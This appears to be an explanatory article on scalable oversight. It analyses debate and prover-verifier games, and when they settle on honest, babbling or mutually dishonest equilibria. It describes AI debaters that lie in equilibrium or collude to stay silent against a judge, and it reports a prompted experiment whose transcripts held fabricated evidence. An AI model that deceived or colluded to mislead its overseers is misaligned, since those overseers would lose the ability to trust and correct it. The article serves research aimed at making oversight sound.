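# Multiple and dishonest equilibria in debate and prover-verifier games

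## What is an oversight game, and why can it have more than one equilibrium?

AI developers train many of their systems by having a person, or a model that imitates a person's verdicts, grade their outputs. Training then makes well-graded behaviour more frequent. This works as long as the grader can tell good work from bad. When a system writes proofs, code or research papers that the grader cannot follow, the grade starts to measure how convincing the work looks. Researchers call the task of giving accurate feedback under these conditions scalable oversight.

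An oversight game is a training game in which AI systems earn reward according to a judge's or verifier's verdict on what they say. In some proposals, a second system looks for flaws in the first one's work. In others, the first system has to supply evidence that a weaker one can check. The designers choose rules meant to reward honesty, and rely on training to find whatever behavior earns reward. But such a game can have several outcomes at which training may settle, and honesty may be only one of them.

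### Debate and the prover-verifier game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the best-known of these games in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems, the debaters, see the same question and each state an answer. They may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either to defend a falsehood. The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a set limit, after which a judge, ideally a human, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Each debater's reward is its chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss.

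The case for honesty rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting primes shows how this could be true. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes below a million. The rules make her also give a count for each half of the range, and since the two must add up to her total, at least one of them is false. Bob points to that half, Alice has to split it again, and after about twenty rounds they are disputing whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can test. Bob never has to show the judge the whole computation, and if Alice were honest, he would have no false count to point to. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that whether anything similar holds for a human judge and a vaguer question is an empirical matter. If it does, they hope that in every equilibrium of the game both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

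In a prover-verifier game, only one system argues. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pairs a powerful but untrusted prover with a weaker, trusted verifier. The prover sends a message about a yes-or-no question, and the verifier then answers the question. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth. Their interests therefore align when the right answer is yes and conflict when it is no. In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a plus sign of a certain colour, but could process only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign. When there was none, it sent the coordinates of the most plausible-looking patch, and the verifier looked there and answered no.

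That verifier nearly has the two properties required of a proof system: completeness, which means that some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and soundness, which means that no prover can trick it into accepting a false one. If a verifier has both, a prover can do no better than to supply valid evidence whenever it exists, which is why people hope that honesty is the stable outcome here too. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) treats debate as a prover-verifier game with two competing provers, so most of what is true of a judge is also true of a verifier.

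### Fixed and learned judges

Designers also have to choose between a fixed judge, which decides the same way throughout training, and a learned judge, which is trained together with the systems it judges.

Irving and colleagues used a fixed judge in their one machine-learning experiment. They trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy, and then froze it. An honest player and a liar, who had to commit to a false digit in advance, took turns revealing pixels to the classifier. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The experimenters assigned the roles, and the players found their moves by searching the game tree. The result suggests that honesty usually beats lying under strong play before this judge, but it doesn't show which strategies two learning debaters would settle on if they were free to choose their answers.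 The experimenters thought training the judge alongside the players would have been a poor test because it requires knowing the truth during the game, which debate is supposed to do without.

Theorists of debate have made the same choice. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) represent human judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns a fixed verdict on any question, and note that all earlier theoretical work on debate did the same.

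Prover-verifier games more often have a learned verifier. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, they trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using samples from the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained the prover against the updated verifier, sometimes in a "helpful" role, where it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and sometimes in a "sneaky" role, where it was rewarded for incorrect solutions that did.

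Whether the judge is fixed or learned determines whether it counts as a player. A fixed judge ignores the debaters only if it did so from the start, but a learned judge adapts to their arguments, and if those arguments are uninformative, the best it can learn to do is ignore them.

### Four kinds of equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In training, a strategy is the system's whole policy for behaving across all questions, not just its line in a single debate. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Every player might do better under a different set of strategies, provided that reaching it requires more than one player to change at the same time.

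*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives nearly the smallest possible example. A sender sees whether the world is in state A or state B, each equally likely, and sends one of two symbols to a receiver. The receiver sees only the symbol and tries to choose the action that matches the state. Both earn 1 if the action matches and nothing otherwise. If the sender uses one symbol for A and the other for B, and the receiver acts accordingly, both earn 1. This equilibrium is honest because the messages lead the judge, here the receiver, to correct answers.

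If the sender instead picks its symbol at random and the receiver ignores it and guesses, both earn 0.5. The receiver gains nothing by using the symbol, because it is unrelated to the state, and the sender gains nothing by making it informative, because the receiver ignores it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. It exists here even though the two players want the same thing. A babbling equilibrium exists whenever messages are cheap talk, meaning they are free to send and impossible to check, and according to *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026), the same is true when two senders compete for the receiver's attention.

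In a pooling equilibrium, senders in different situations send the same message, so the judge cannot tell the situations apart. A sender that transmits the first symbol in both states is pooling, and when messages take no effort to produce, this is much the same as babbling. Pooling differs from babbling when messages do take effort. For example, provers with right answers and provers with wrong ones might all write a long, confident derivation because the judge would reject anyone who left it out. The judge then responds to the form of the message but learns nothing about whether the answer is right.

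In a mutually dishonest equilibrium, both debaters make false or misleading claims, and neither gains by switching to the truth. This is worse than silence because the judge may well believe the claims. Irving and colleagues pointed out that if the rules rewarded both debaters for appearing honest together, they could collude on lies that agree with each other. Zero-sum rewards remove the incentive to collude, but they do not help when the judge holds a false belief so firmly that a debater who contradicts it loses.

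### Proof or noise

The following small prover-verifier game has both a good and a bad equilibrium. A claim is true with probability 0.4, and only the prover knows whether it is true. The prover can either send a checkable proof whenever the claim is true or always send noise. False claims have no valid proofs. The verifier can either check what it receives and accept only valid proofs, or reject everything without checking. The verifier's payoff is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.05 if it checks. The prover's payoff is 1 when the verifier accepts.

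If the prover sends proofs and the verifier checks them, every verdict is correct. The verifier's average payoff is 0.95, because checking subtracts 0.05 from the 1 it gets for a correct verdict. The prover wins in the 40% of cases where the claim is true. If the prover sends noise and the verifier checks, the verifier finds no valid proof and rejects everything. It is right about the 60% of claims that are false, so its average payoff is 0.60 minus 0.05, or 0.55. If the verifier always rejects without checking, its average payoff is 0.60 whatever the prover does.

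| | Verifier checks | Verifier always rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Prover sends proofs | verifier 0.95, prover 0.4 | verifier 0.60, prover 0 |
| Prover sends noise | verifier 0.55, prover 0 | verifier 0.60, prover 0 |

In the top-left cell, (proof, check), a prover that switched to noise would fall from 0.4 to 0, and a verifier that stopped checking would fall from 0.95 to 0.60. Neither gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium, the honest one. In the bottom-right cell, (noise, reject), a verifier that started checking would drop from 0.60 to 0.55 because it would spend effort inspecting noise. A prover that started writing proofs would still get 0 because the verifier rejects them unread. This cell is therefore also an equilibrium, known as a babbling equilibrium, and both players are worse off in it than in the honest one. Anil and colleagues found the same failure in their own game,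 where no player can adopt a proof protocol unilaterally, and named it the coordination problem.

Suppose the prover sends a proof in a fraction *q* of the true cases and noise otherwise. A verifier that checks is right about all the false claims and a fraction *q* of the true ones, so it earns 0.6 + 0.4*q* − 0.05, where 0.05 is the penalty for checking. This exceeds the 0.60 from rejecting every claim when *q* is greater than one eighth. For example, checking earns 0.59 if the prover sends proofs in one tenth of the true cases, and 0.63 if it sends them in one fifth. The threshold is the penalty for checking divided by the probability that the claim is true, so it rises when the penalty grows or true claims become rarer. With a penalty of 0.2, the prover would have to send proofs in more than half the true cases to make checking worthwhile.

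In the game so far, the players can leave the bad equilibrium by accident. Against a verifier that always rejects, the prover gets 0 whether it sends a proof or noise, so nothing stops it from drifting towards proofs. If it comes to send proofs more than one eighth of the time, the verifier's best reply becomes checking, and the prover then earns more from proofs than from noise.

Any penalty for writing proofs removes this way out. Suppose each proof costs the prover a small amount *k*, perhaps as a penalty on length. Writing proofs for a verifier that rejects everything now earns −0.4*k*, while noise still earns 0. With *k* at 0.01, the average loss is only 0.004, but training still pushes against it. The equilibrium is now strict, which means that each player does worse by changing strategy alone, whereas before the prover would have gained nothing. In the honest equilibrium, the prover's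 payoff falls only slightly, from 0.4 to 0.396. Escape now requires the verifier to change strategy, either alone or together with the prover. If the verifier checks with some probability and otherwise rejects, writing proofs benefits the prover once that probability exceeds *k*, here one in a hundred. But a verifier facing pure noise loses by checking even that often.

### Existing and being reached

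The proof-or-noise game has an honest equilibrium, but proving this would not rule out a training run that ends at (noise, reject). Such a run need not look broken, because the rewards would level off and the verifier would still be right 60% of the time. Garrido-Merchán describes a run that ends with an unused channel in the same way, as one that has converged to the wrong equilibrium and that a better optimiser would not fix.

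*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that a system trained by debate is safe. It separates a claim about the game from a claim about training. The first is that in any approximate global equilibrium, the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases. The second is that training has reached such an equilibrium, and it has three parts. A pair of models that plays the equilibrium with realistic computing power must exist. Training must have converged to a local equilibrium, one that neither player can improve on by small changes to its parameters. That local equilibrium must also be an approximate global one. A proof could settle the first part, and flattening returns from training are some evidence for the second. The third would require assurance that the models are not steering away from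 strategies that would get them more reward, and Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get that assurance. They think this is the main obstacle, but call that view "mostly a hunch".

The proof-or-noise game suggests that the hunch is too narrow when the judge learns. At (noise, reject), neither player could earn more by switching to any other strategy while the other's stays fixed, so the bad equilibrium is itself a global one. The players would not escape it by each exploring more on their own. A designer would have to show that every equilibrium is honest, which is a much stronger requirement than showing that one is.

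Theorems about debate often explicitly assume that training reaches the right equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) guarantees a correct answer with high probability if the question meets certain assumptions and the training method converges to the right kind of equilibrium. Li and colleagues offer a stronger result, a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning a best choice whatever the opponent does. This should make honesty easier to learn, though their judge is still fixed and training still has to find the strategy.

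Whether training finds it is far less certain. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, should settle at optimal play. They worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies without practice, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Kirchner and colleagues likewise say they have no formal guarantee of finding their equilibrium efficiently with neural networks. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents in prover-estimator games, and the agents drifted into degenerate or uninformative play. Direct evidence from training is still scarce because most public experiments have used debate to help a judge evaluate answers, and few have used it as a training reward, according to the research note *debate with self play best of n optimization*.

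## Can both debaters lie in equilibrium when the judge is fixed?

Both debaters can lie in equilibrium, but with a fixed judge and zero-sum rewards, mutual honesty and mutual lying are rarely both equilibria of the same game. The exceptions are ties, where lying and telling the truth win equally often. Training in the proof-or-noise game could end in the worse of two equilibria, but in a zero-sum debate the more common danger is that the dishonest equilibrium is the only one.

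### Why zero-sum equilibria rarely conflict

With a fixed judge, debate is a two-player zero-sum game. *Zero Sum Games* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) proves that all equilibria of such a game give the same payoffs. Suppose that player 1 gets *v* in some equilibrium. Player 2 cannot push player 1 below *v* by switching strategy, because the switch would raise player 2's own payoff, which is impossible in equilibrium. Player 1's strategy therefore guarantees at least *v*. No other strategy guarantees more, because player 1 can get at most *v* against player 2's equilibrium strategy. So *v* is the most that player 1 can guarantee, which is the same whichever equilibrium we started from. Game theorists call it the value of the game.

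The equilibria are also interchangeable. If the strategies (x, y) form one equilibrium and (x′, y′) form another, then (x, y′) and (x′, y) are equilibria too. The textbook chapter *Strictly Competitive Games* points out that this spares the players a coordination problem, since each can play its half of any equilibrium without knowing which one the other has chosen. The equilibria of the proof-or-noise game are not interchangeable. If the prover plays its half of the honest equilibrium and the verifier plays its half of the babbling one, the prover writes proofs that the verifier rejects unread, and the verifier would gain by checking them. A learned judge creates the same coordination problem in debate, because it is a third player and the theorem covers only two.

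### Truth against a lie

Suppose two debaters each choose simultaneously between the true answer to a question and one particular false answer. If they choose the same answer, each wins half the time. If they differ, the truthful one wins with probability *p*, which depends on the question and the judge. The table gives the first debater's chance of winning, and the second wins the rest of the time.

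| | Second debater tells the truth | Second debater lies |
|---|---|---|
| First debater tells the truth | 1/2 | *p* |
| First debater lies | 1 − *p* | 1/2 |

With *p* at 0.7, a debater facing a liar wins 70% of debates by telling the truth and 50% by lying. Against a truthful opponent, the debater wins 50% by telling the truth and 30% by lying. Telling the truth is better against either opponent, so mutual truth is the only equilibrium. With *p* at 0.3, lying is better against either opponent, so mutual lying is the only equilibrium. With *p* at exactly 0.5, each debater wins 50% of debates whatever either one does, so nobody gains by switching and every combination is an equilibrium.

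If mutual truth and mutual lying are both equilibria, then truth against a lie must also be one, because equilibria in this game are interchangeable. It must have the same payoff of 1/2, so mutual truth and mutual lying can both be equilibria only when *p* is 1/2.

When *p* is below one half, the debaters lie without any collusion. A judge's firm false belief can push *p* this low, and Irving and colleagues note that human judges tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Their experiment with handwritten digits also suggests that *p* varies from question to question. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and a 4 was particularly easy to pass off as a 9. They suspect this happened because players could reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest player could not disprove an 8 by pointing to a black spot where an 8 would be white. A system trained with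 such a judge might have a single equilibrium in which it is honest about most images and lies about some of the 4s.

Most questions have more than one wrong answer, but telling the truth is still the only equilibrium if the truth beats each lie more than half the time. In a symmetric game, an equilibrium strategy has to guarantee winning at least half the time, and a debater that sometimes lies wins less than half the time against one that never does. If even one lie beats the truth more than half the time, always telling the truth is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose that the truth beats lie A, lie A beats lie B, and lie B beats the truth, each with probability 0.7. As in rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to give each of the three answers a third of the time.

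The incentives also weaken as *p* approaches one half. When *p* is 0.51, a liar facing another liar gains only one percentage point by switching to the truth. Training finds approximate equilibria at best. If we count any outcome where neither debater can gain more than two percentage points by switching, mutual truth and mutual lying both qualify for every *p* from 0.48 to 0.52. In practice, then, a near-tie can be enough for both debaters to lie.

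### When the judge runs out of time

One cause is a judge who can hear only part of the evidence. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a debate in which both sides know the facts, choose their answers simultaneously and then alternate arguments. They treat the judge as part of the rules. If both debaters argue as well as they can, each pair of answers has a fixed expected payoff, so choosing answers is a larger version of the game in the table above. They call a debate truth-promoting only if every equilibrium leads to the true answer.

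In the simplest version of the model, the world is a long list of numbers, called features, and the correct answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each argument reveals one feature. The judge hears *N* arguments from each side and updates its beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins, by a margin equal to the difference between the two answers' distances from that belief. The model leaves out false statements about features, on the grounds that the opponent would expose them and the judge could check, so a debater can mislead only by choosing which features to reveal.

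Whoever speaks last has an advantage. Suppose that, under best play, the judge ends at 0.3 if the last speaker wants a low number and at 0.7 if the last speaker wants a high one. Kovařík and Carey prove that when a coin toss decides the order, the optimal answers are exactly those from 0.3 to 0.7. If one debater answers 0.3 and the other 0.7, whoever speaks last wins by 0.4, so each debater averages zero. Answers outside the range do worse. A debater that answers 0.8 against 0.5 wins by 0.1 when it speaks last and loses by 0.3 when it speaks first, so it loses by 0.1 on average.

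So if the true answer is 0.7, both debaters saying 0.7 is an equilibrium, and so is both saying 0.3. This is the same tie as at *p* = 1/2, but over a range of answers. Designers can usefully measure the width of this range, because the worst equilibrium is always wrong by at least half of it. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order of speaking changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

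When the answer depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them alone. The range then shrinks to the truth, and every equilibrium is honest. This guarantee fails with one more feature. Suppose that the answer is 1 if *N* + 1 features all have their maximum value and 0 otherwise, and that the judge initially assigns zero probability to their all being at the maximum. If they are, an honest debater can reveal only *N* of them while the opponent talks about irrelevant features, and the judge ends up believing 0. The range now contains only 0, so in the only equilibrium both debaters give the false answer, even though the judge is unbiased and makes no reasoning error.

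Another of their examples produces ties instead. The question is whether the number of 1s in a long list is odd. The judge expects nearly every entry to be 0, but every entry is 1. Each revealed 1 flips the judge's verdict, and each time the judge is confident that the remaining entries are 0. The last speaker can reveal either another 1 or an irrelevant feature, so it gets whichever verdict it wants. The optimal answers range from 0 to 1, so any pair of answers is an equilibrium.

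The range always narrows to a single answer when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as is roughly true of the pros and cons of buying a car. Each piece then shifts the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by a fixed amount, so the order of speaking doesn't matter and each side uses its strongest pieces. The resulting answer may still be wrong. Suppose one piece worth 3 favours "yes", ten pieces worth 1 each favour "no", and the judge starts at even odds. All the evidence together comes to −7, or about a 0.1% chance of "yes". If each debater can present only two pieces, the judge's log-odds end at 3 − 2 = 1, and both debaters answer 73%. If each could present ten, both would give the right answer.

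Longer debates also help in another of their special cases, where each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature and each feature matters at most half as much as the one before it. Kovařík and Carey prove that if each side makes *N* arguments, the error is at most *L*/2^*k*, where *k* is √*N* rounded down and *L* limits how sharply the answer can change with the features. With 25 arguments from each side, the error is at most *L*/32.

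### Replies that never run out

Debates in ordinary language can also tie because every objection invites another objection. Two alignment researchers, Rohin Shah and Abram Demski, argued about this in the comments on Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Demski had assumed that every dishonest argument has an honest refutation that would convince the judge. Shah pointed out that if debaters can find these refutations, honesty is an equilibrium even with zero-sum rewards, because an honest debater can always answer a lie and so loses nothing by being honest.

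That argument shows that an honest equilibrium exists. To show that it is the only one, Shah also had to assume that chains of convincing replies end before the debate does. If they do, the honest debater eventually makes a point to which the liar has no convincing answer, and wins. If every true point has a convincing false reply, the two sides can go on refuting each other until time runs out. Whoever spoke last then wins, and if the stopping point is random, each side is equally likely to win. Shah also expected an intermediate case to be possible, in which most chains end and honesty is usually the better strategy, but some lies do as well as the truth.

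Demski gave an example of a chain of arguments that need not end. One debater says that 2 + 2 is 4. The other says it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. Asked to defend 2 + 3 = 6, the second debater can say that 2 + 4 is 7, and so on. Each claim rests only on the next, so the debate never reaches one with independent support. Any judge can do this sum, but the same trick could work on a subject where the judge can't check the individual claims. Shah replied that the rules could require the debate to explore both sides' arguments in parallel, which would take twice as much work but stop the liar from keeping the discussion on its own endless chain.

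They also disagreed about a debater whose opponent has already given the true answer. Demski pointed out that this debater has no honest objection to make but might still get the last word by making a string of false ones. Shah thought this mattered less if debaters answer simultaneously, since both can then choose the truth, as Irving and colleagues' rules allow. Demski eventually agreed that honesty is an equilibrium in this setting but called it an extremely weak one. If the outcome depends only on who speaks last, the second debater does equally well by lying.

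If neither debater can find the flaw in a long false argument, the judge has little reason to trust it less than a sound argument of the same length. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a protocol to counter such arguments. Under its definition, a protocol succeeds only if every equilibrium gives correct answers to almost all questions.

### Paying debaters to concede

Demski's essay proposed giving up zero-sum rewards to remove the incentive to fight for the last word. One debater makes a proposal, and then the two take turns refuting the previous statement or conceding. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement would be decisive if nobody answered it. A convincing refutation earns 1 point, and the debater it refutes loses 2. Conceding earns 0. In Demski's example, the first AI advises someone who has found $100 to buy a kitten. The second objects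 that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, the first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and the second concedes. Each has gained 1 point and lost 2, so both finish on −1.

The penalty is larger than the prize to make conceding attractive. Suppose that the debate continues after each turn with probability 0.9, and that a debater facing a true statement is considering a false refutation. The debater would gain 1 point immediately, but an honest opponent would refute the lie if the debate continued. If the penalty for being refuted were only 1 point, the expected gain from lying would be 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so lying would be worthwhile. With the 2-point penalty, it is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so conceding is better. If both debaters expect each other to be honest, neither gains by lying, so honesty is an equilibrium.

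Demski recognised that there may be other equilibria. Suppose every argument, true or false, has a false reply that convinces the judge. Shah described how the first debater could then open with a lie and the second concede, because the first would answer even an honest refutation with another convincing lie. With the numbers above, this can be an equilibrium. If the first debater answers every objection and the second never persists, an honest refutation earns the second debater 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, against 0 for conceding. The first debater would gain a point by carrying out its threat to answer. The second debater therefore avoids honest refutation because of the same penalty that deterred lying in the honest equilibrium. Since nobody challenges the opening statement, the first debater gets 0 whether the statement is true or false, so the rewards give it no reason to tell the truth.

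Demski compared this situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if they cooperate, but each gains by betraying the other. Here a debater can gain 1 point by making its opponent lose 2. Each loses a point per round if both keep attacking, and nothing if both hold back. In the debate game, though, the players alternate and can resign at any time. A debater unsure of its opponent's honesty may well resign at once to avoid repeatedly losing 2 points.

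This makes training harder to interpret, because debaters also concede at the first opportunity in the honest equilibrium, where there is nothing to object to. A developer who saw only short debates could not tell whether the second debater conceded because the proposal was honest or because a challenge would have lost. Early concessions would also leave the systems with little practice at exposing lies.

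Vojtěch Kovařík had already argued, in a post that Demski's essay quotes, that debate has to be zero-sum. Kovařík imagines a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should speak up if a confused judge declares a draw, but does better to keep quiet if both debaters lose when the judge is confused. Any rule that lets the debaters' combined reward vary can give them a shared interest in silence, which Kovařík and Carey summarise as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". The combined reward varies under Demski's rules, because every successful refutation lowers it by a point. Demski replied that Kovařík's example was mainly an argument against penalising unclear debates, but accepted that the general worry applied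 to the new rules outside their honest equilibrium.

Demski had given up zero-sum rewards because a liar might be able to keep arguing forever. Shah went further and argued that if every statement has a convincing reply, no way of scoring the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium. Nothing in the structure of such a game distinguishes true statements from false ones, so for every honest policy there should be one that is sometimes dishonest and earns just as much. Demski accepted this and added a note to the essay conceding that it gave little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring.

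Demski still preferred a weaker assumption than Shah's requirement that convincing lies eventually run out, namely that convincing false replies might always exist but be harder to find than true ones. Sufficiently capable debaters would then have both honest and dishonest equilibria, but training might reach the honest one first. By Demski's rough calculation, with 1 point to gain and 2 to lose, challenging a lie is worthwhile only if the challenge is more than twice as likely to succeed as the liar's next reply. For this to be a general argument for honesty, that condition has to hold even when the lie is the easiest one to defend and the truth is the hardest to explain.

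## When do debaters' messages tell the judge nothing?

So far *p*, the chance that the truth beats a lie, has been a given number. It can exceed one half only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones, and cheap talk doesn't make them easier to defend. Cheap talk always allows a babbling equilibrium, and if the debaters must argue opposite sides, no other equilibrium is better for the judge.

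### Why babbling is always an equilibrium

In Garrido-Merchán's two-symbol example, the sender's messages were random, so the receiver ignored them, and the sender then had no reason to change. The same reasoning holds in any cheap-talk game. If the judge's prior (its belief before it hears any messages) is 0.4 that the claim is true, it ignores random messages, always answers "no", and is right 60% of the time.

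The argument holds whatever the sender wants, and for any number of senders and rounds. If the random messages cover everything a sender could say, the judge has no off-path messages to interpret. When the players' interests overlap, babbling usually exists alongside better equilibria. In Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model, for example, even a somewhat biased sender can convey some information.

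### Why opposed debaters can do no better

Suppose two debaters both know whether the claim is true. The yes-debater earns 1 if the judge says "yes", and the no-debater earns 1 if the judge says "no". They cannot change sides, and each can send any message without penalty, whether the claim is true or false.

The judge sees only the transcript, so whatever rule the judge uses to reach a verdict, a given transcript is equally likely to produce a "yes" whether the claim is true or false. The debaters therefore play the same zero-sum game in both cases. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so in equilibrium the yes-debater wins with the same probability *v* whether the claim is true or false.

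With a prior of 0.4, the judge's accuracy is 0.4*v* + 0.6(1 − *v*), or 0.6 − 0.2*v*. This is never more than the 0.6 it would get by always saying "no". A learned judge can choose to always say "no", so it gets exactly 0.6 in every equilibrium. A fixed judge may do worse. If the yes-debater can persuade it half the time, its accuracy is 0.5. The messages may still differ a little between true and false claims, because the debaters can be indifferent between several messages, but a learned judge could never improve its accuracy by acting on the difference.

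This is a more serious problem than in the proof-or-noise game, where training might miss a good equilibrium. Here no good equilibrium exists, so better optimisation would not help.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, prove a closely related result. They show that in the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, debate between fixed opposite sides adds nothing to what the judge already knew. Debate did help in two earlier experiments, which they suggest is because those debaters had reached an informative equilibrium. But the zero-sum argument rules that out within their model, because every equilibrium produces the same verdicts equally often. The experiments more likely violated one of the model's assumptions. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, language models tended to be more persuasive when they argued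 for the correct answer, so they could not argue both sides equally well.

Real judges may also find it hard to ignore a debate. Chen and colleagues had pairs of language models debate whether another model's output contained a mistake. For four of the six pairs, the judge scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better debater did alone, on a measure that gives most weight to catching mistakes. The transcripts contained fabricated evidence and overconfident claims. Because the models were prompted, not trained to play the game, the experiment shows what a judge can lose by listening to a debate but doesn't show what strategies the debaters and judge would reach through training.

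Economists have similar results for a single sender. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) shows that if every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate as much as possible, all the stationary equilibria (those in which behaviour doesn't change over time) are babbling, however many rounds of talk the rules allow. Kamada and Siththaranjan (2024), in *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, show that when the receiver has only two actions, whether an informative equilibrium exists depends on how well the receiver's preferences align with the sender's. With more actions, they find that communication can be informative even if the preferences are perfectly misaligned.

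The number of possible verdicts matters in debate too. If the judge can also declare a draw, worth half a win to each side, then a certain draw gives each debater the same expected payoff as a coin toss between "yes" and "no". Different verdicts can then give the debaters equal payoffs, so the verdict can depend on the truth. But such equilibria are fragile because they require senders to be exactly indifferent. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) cites a proof by Diehl and Kuzmics that, in one well-known class of these games, no informative equilibrium survives slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences.

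### Debaters who can agree, or who know different things

The result fails under Irving and colleagues' rules because they let both debaters give the same answer. Suppose the judge accepts any answer the debaters agree on and tosses a coin when they differ. If both tell the truth, the judge is always right, and a debater that switched to a lie would still win half the time. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium even though the messages are cheap talk. The equilibrium is weak, though, because with a fixed judge of this kind a debater does equally well by lying, as in the earlier tie at *p* = 1/2.

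Messages can also inform the judge when the debaters' interests partly agree. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* analyses two senders with opposite biases who nevertheless want the same decision in extreme cases. Suppose a drug's net benefit is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10, and a patient wants it if the benefit is above 0. The manufacturer recommends it if the benefit is above −4, and the insurer only if it is above 6. If both recommend the drug, the patient learns that the benefit is above 6, and if both oppose it, that the benefit is below −4. If they disagree, the patient learns only that the benefit is between −4 and 6, which averages 1, and takes the drug. A more biased insurer, with a threshold of 9, would agree with the manufacturer less often. Debaters who care only about winning never want the same decision, so in this limiting case their messages tell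 the judge nothing.

The result also requires both debaters to know the answer. Suppose the claim is that two fair coins landed on the same side, and each debater has seen only one of them. If they report simultaneously and honestly, the judge learns the answer. Neither debater can gain by lying, because a false report is as likely to break a match as to create one. But if the no-debater hears the other report first, it can always report the opposite side, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

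### Evidence the judge can check

For debate to be useful, the yes-debater has to win more often when the claim is true than when it is false, but a small difference may not improve the judge's accuracy. If the yes-debater wins with probability *v*₁ when the claim is true and *v*₀ when it is false, a judge with a prior of 0.4 has accuracy 0.4*v*₁ + 0.6(1 − *v*₀). This beats the 0.6 the judge would get by always answering no only if *v*₁ is more than one and a half times *v*₀. If only one claim in ten is true, *v*₁ has to be more than nine times *v*₀.

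A judge that can check things makes this difference by changing the game. In the formal model of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the verifier defines a separate zero-sum game for each input. When the claim is true, the debater arguing for it has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain probability of winning, whatever the opponent does.

The strongest results are for settings where neither side can produce false evidence. Suppose each side can also prove the exact state of the world without effort or expense, or can choose to reveal less. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* shows that with two opposed senders, the receiver then makes the right decision in every equilibrium. If an equilibrium sometimes led to "no" when "yes" was correct, the side that wants "yes" could prove it and force the right verdict. The same is true for the other side when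 "no" is correct. Opposed interests, which made cheap talk uninformative, now ensure that one side always wants to reveal the truth.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines how much the decision-maker has to know for this to work. A strategically sophisticated decision-maker that knows which facts matter and what the parties want may not need competition between them, because it can treat a single party's missing evidence as a sign that the evidence was unfavourable. An unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker generally cannot rely on competition alone. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge. This is encouraging for debate, where the judge is supposed to know less than the debaters, but the result assumes that the judge recognises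 the evidence when it sees it.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models capability tests as certificates that an AI system can withhold but not fake, because a strong system can fail a test on purpose but a weak one cannot pass it. For many questions, however, no single message proves the answer, which is how Kovařík and Carey's judge could reach the wrong conclusion after hearing only true statements.

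Debate between opposed sides still adds nothing if the judge has a private hint but nothing else to check. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and that the hint points to "yes" 70% of the time when the answer is "yes" and 30% of the time when it is "no". For any given exchange of messages, the judge's chance of saying "yes" can then differ by at most 40 percentage points between the two cases. The values of the two games can't differ by more than that either, so the judge's accuracy is at most 70%, which the hint alone would give.

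Debaters' messages can help the judge when they have to describe many facts. Suppose the question is whether a list of ten random binary digits contains an odd number of 1s, and each debater must state a full list that supports its side. The judge privately knows one digit, chosen at random, which alone gives no information about the answer. The lying debater has to misstate at least one digit. If it misstates only one, the judge catches the lie one time in ten and otherwise tosses a coin. The correct answer then wins with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, slightly better than guessing.

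If the judge can instead look up any one digit after hearing both lists, it can choose a digit on which the lists differ, so it always decides correctly. Being able to check the point in dispute helps the judge most. Kovařík and Carey give their judge this ability, limited to one feature per debate.

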